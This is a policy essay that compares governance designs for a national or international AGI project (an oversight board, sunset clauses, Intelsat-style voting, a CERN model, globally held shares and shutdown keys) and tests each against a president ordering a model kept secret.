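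Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing her AGI project's board roughly as the United States chooses its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five experts to that board, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A supermajority of the AGI project's board would have to agree that a model was safe before the project trained it, used it internally or connected it to new systems.

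A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could audit the project. Employees who objected to a decision would get a hearing outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by sending a representative. Hastings-Woodhouse would also protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Current law protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove for a technology nobody fully understands.

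The nuclear board's experience suggests that these auditors could have their recommendations rejected and their access restricted. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to sites and information, and Congress had to strengthen the board's legal rights the next year. Without support from Congress, an inspector could have been left with the narrower access.

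The AGI board's binding powers would resemble those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over power stations, but such powers don't protect the people who exercise them from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of that commission, who said he was given no cause.

Her board would also rule only on technical safety, as far as it could separate that from strategy. She leaves decisions about how to use AI to the wider government and excludes the risk of concentrated power from her plan. The board could therefore block a model that might escape human control, but it might have no say if a president used a controllable model against his opponents.

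### An end date

If the law creating the project had an end date, supporters would have to win a vote to keep it running. If the project were permanent and the president vetoed a bill to close it, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. If the project's authority expired after five years, a majority in either chamber could end it by refusing to renew it.

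Expiry dates sometimes work. The provision behind the telephone records programme lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. But in 2012, 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed another surveillance power, which covers foreigners' messages held by American companies. Members may find it hard to vote against a security programme when officials warn that ending it would help an enemy.

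After its end date, the project would still have its models and chips, so the law would have to name their new owners in advance. Those owners would need staff who could run them. The railways went back to companies that still existed. Regular sharing of weights would help such companies stay in business, so an end date and weight sharing work better together than separately.

### An allied project led by the United States

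Foreign governments may be able to resist a president when Congress and the courts can't. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. They would start with one jointly funded data centre and one frontier model, then invest more if that succeeded. Eventually, they might bring all the largest training runs into the project.

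Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, such as legitimacy and safety. He ranks the allied project first on five of them, second on security and last on feasibility. He ranks a national project as the most open to misuse and the most likely to provoke conflict. These are his own judgements, and he admits that the field has no consensus.

He considers giving members equal votes or votes weighted by funding, but expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the other members. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost of development and get different levels of access. Washington removed Turkey from that programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, which is a warning to junior partners.

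Allies could object or leave. Leaving would matter because the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts. Belfield thinks allies could even threaten to start their own project, though he doubts this threat would be credible from Asian countries that rely on American protection.

The United States could easily seize the project, because the data centres would be on American soil and American agencies would guard them. Belfield suggests that the project could reduce this danger by sending its finished weights to licensed organisations in each member country, much as a central enrichment plant would send uranium to power stations. Members would then keep the latest model even if the United States shut them out, unless it had already withheld that model.

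### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, uses a different precedent. Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first global network of communications satellites. Its first agreements, in 1964, gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these decisions, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the European members couldn't block those decisions indefinitely.

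These agreements were temporary, and the United States kept its promise to renegotiate them. From 1973 new rules capped its vote at 40 percent, and the American company that managed the system began to hand over control. This is encouraging evidence that a dominant country can give up power on schedule, although American officials had expected their lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought accepts that Washington might be less willing to make a similar deal if its lead in AI were growing, and leaves open whether anybody could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

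MacAskill turned the precedent into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would split 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 percent. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other governments, companies and individuals, but only governments could vote.

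The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model or changing the limits on its instructions, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders for these decisions.

MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the founders' agreement, which could make a big difference. Suppose companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent. Their shares would carry no votes, so the American share of the votes that remained would be:

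52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 percent

If two-thirds meant two-thirds of those votes, Washington could make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. Negotiators would need to restore the founders' agreement, or fix each country's percentage regardless of who bought the other shares.

MacAskill proposes physical and technical safeguards as well as votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each country a part, so that decrypting them would require at least six of the nine. This would protect a stored copy better than one in use. Chips need decrypted weights to run a model, so soldiers who took over a data centre might find a working copy inside.

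His treaty would be temporary too. Members would have to agree permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. An expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived, so anyone who liked the temporary terms would have a reason to influence the committee. The draft has no withdrawal clause. International law generally lets a country leave such a treaty only if the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, though a country could still stop paying or supplying equipment.

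### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is another common model. Its member states fund it jointly, and each has one vote on its council. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. If an AI project copied these rules, no country could dominate it through money alone.

CERN works partly because its particle collider would be of little use to anyone who seized it, including its host countries, Switzerland and France. The host of an AGI project might gain a great deal by seizing it. Belfield thinks a joint project with China would be neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and members could steal the models.

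In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could protect its secrets with staff from all over the world, or keep pace with companies. He thinks it might be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to rival powers. But for it to be the only AGI project, every capable country would also have to agree to close its own, which he considers very unlikely at present.

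### A company with shareholders everywhere

Bostrom would rather leave AGI to one or more companies that sell shares worldwide. In his example, anyone can buy ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Other shares carry 10 or 1,000 votes, and the company might reserve those for citizens of countries that accept common AI rules, or for founders and other important parties. A single country might own up to 20 percent. Investors who disliked the company's decisions could sell their shares.

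Bostrom argues that an AI company open to investors worldwide would be more representative than a national project. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so an American project would exclude everyone else from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. An American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if all Americans shared it equally, while he guesses that the figure for world share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. The difference is small, and if some shares carried 1,000 votes each, control could be much more unequal than profit.

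The company's home government could still block unsafe products and stop training, but it would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom wants to deter it from breaking that promise. The company would put data centres and some of its intellectual property abroad, and powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government seized it.

Foreign governments could also hold shutdown keys. Suppose nine countries each send a regular signed message to the American data centres, which run only if they receive at least four of these messages. Any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but no country could do so alone.

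These protections also weaken one check on private power, the home government's ability to seize a dangerous company. They would make Bostrom's company harder to seize even if its chief executive were planning a coup. Bostrom sees an advantage in a company and a government both having substantial power, but this requires the government to keep enough control to stop the company. Storing model weights in a data centre abroad would make that control harder to keep.

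| Design | Who votes | Who can leave | Who could seize it | What outsiders hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led allied partnership | Washington decides after consulting | Allies and companies | The United States | Chip industries, and perhaps copies of the weights |
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, mostly by investment | The draft doesn't settle this | The United States could take the half on its soil | Data centres abroad, parts of the weights and shutdown switches |
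| CERN for AI | One vote for each member state, if it followed CERN | Members | The host country | Money and staff |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, unequally | Any investor, by selling | The host government, at a high cost | Data centres abroad and perhaps shutdown keys |

### If a president ordered a model kept secret

Suppose a state project finishes a model much better than any on the market, and the president, citing national security, orders the project to give it only to the White House. The order might well be lawful, so an AI that refused only unlawful orders would probably obey it. A safety board might not object either, if the model was safe.

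If a project that was meant to share its base models withheld a new one, the companies would soon notice. They could sue, but judges might again defer to the executive on national security. Congress could refuse to fund the project, though this might take months and the president's party might prevent it. The companies would still have the previous model and could try to build a better one if the law had left them enough chips. Otherwise they would fall further behind with each model the project kept to itself.

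Under the Intelsat plan, the president could legally withhold a model, because releasing one needs a two-thirds majority and the United States' 52 percent of the votes is enough to block it. The rule makes a reckless release difficult but does not make the project share its models. The plan does protect the allies against exclusive American use, because the White House would need other founders to decrypt the weights. If it took a working copy from an American data centre, the allies could use their shutdown switches and stop supplying chips. Stopping the supply would have little effect for months, since the chips already installed would keep working.

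Under Bostrom's plan, the president could probably forbid the company to sell the model, but would have more trouble getting exclusive use of it. The directors could refuse and go to court while the data centres abroad kept running. They could also accept, if the government paid enough. Foreign investors could then do little about it, because large shareholders might welcome the contract. If there were several companies instead of one, the president would have to restrain all of them to keep the capability from everyone else.

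The shutdown keys are the fastest check in either international plan, provided American engineers haven't found a way to bypass them. Their holders might also be reluctant to use them. Switching off data centres during a crisis could look like an attack on the United States, and Japan and South Korea depend on American forces for their defence.
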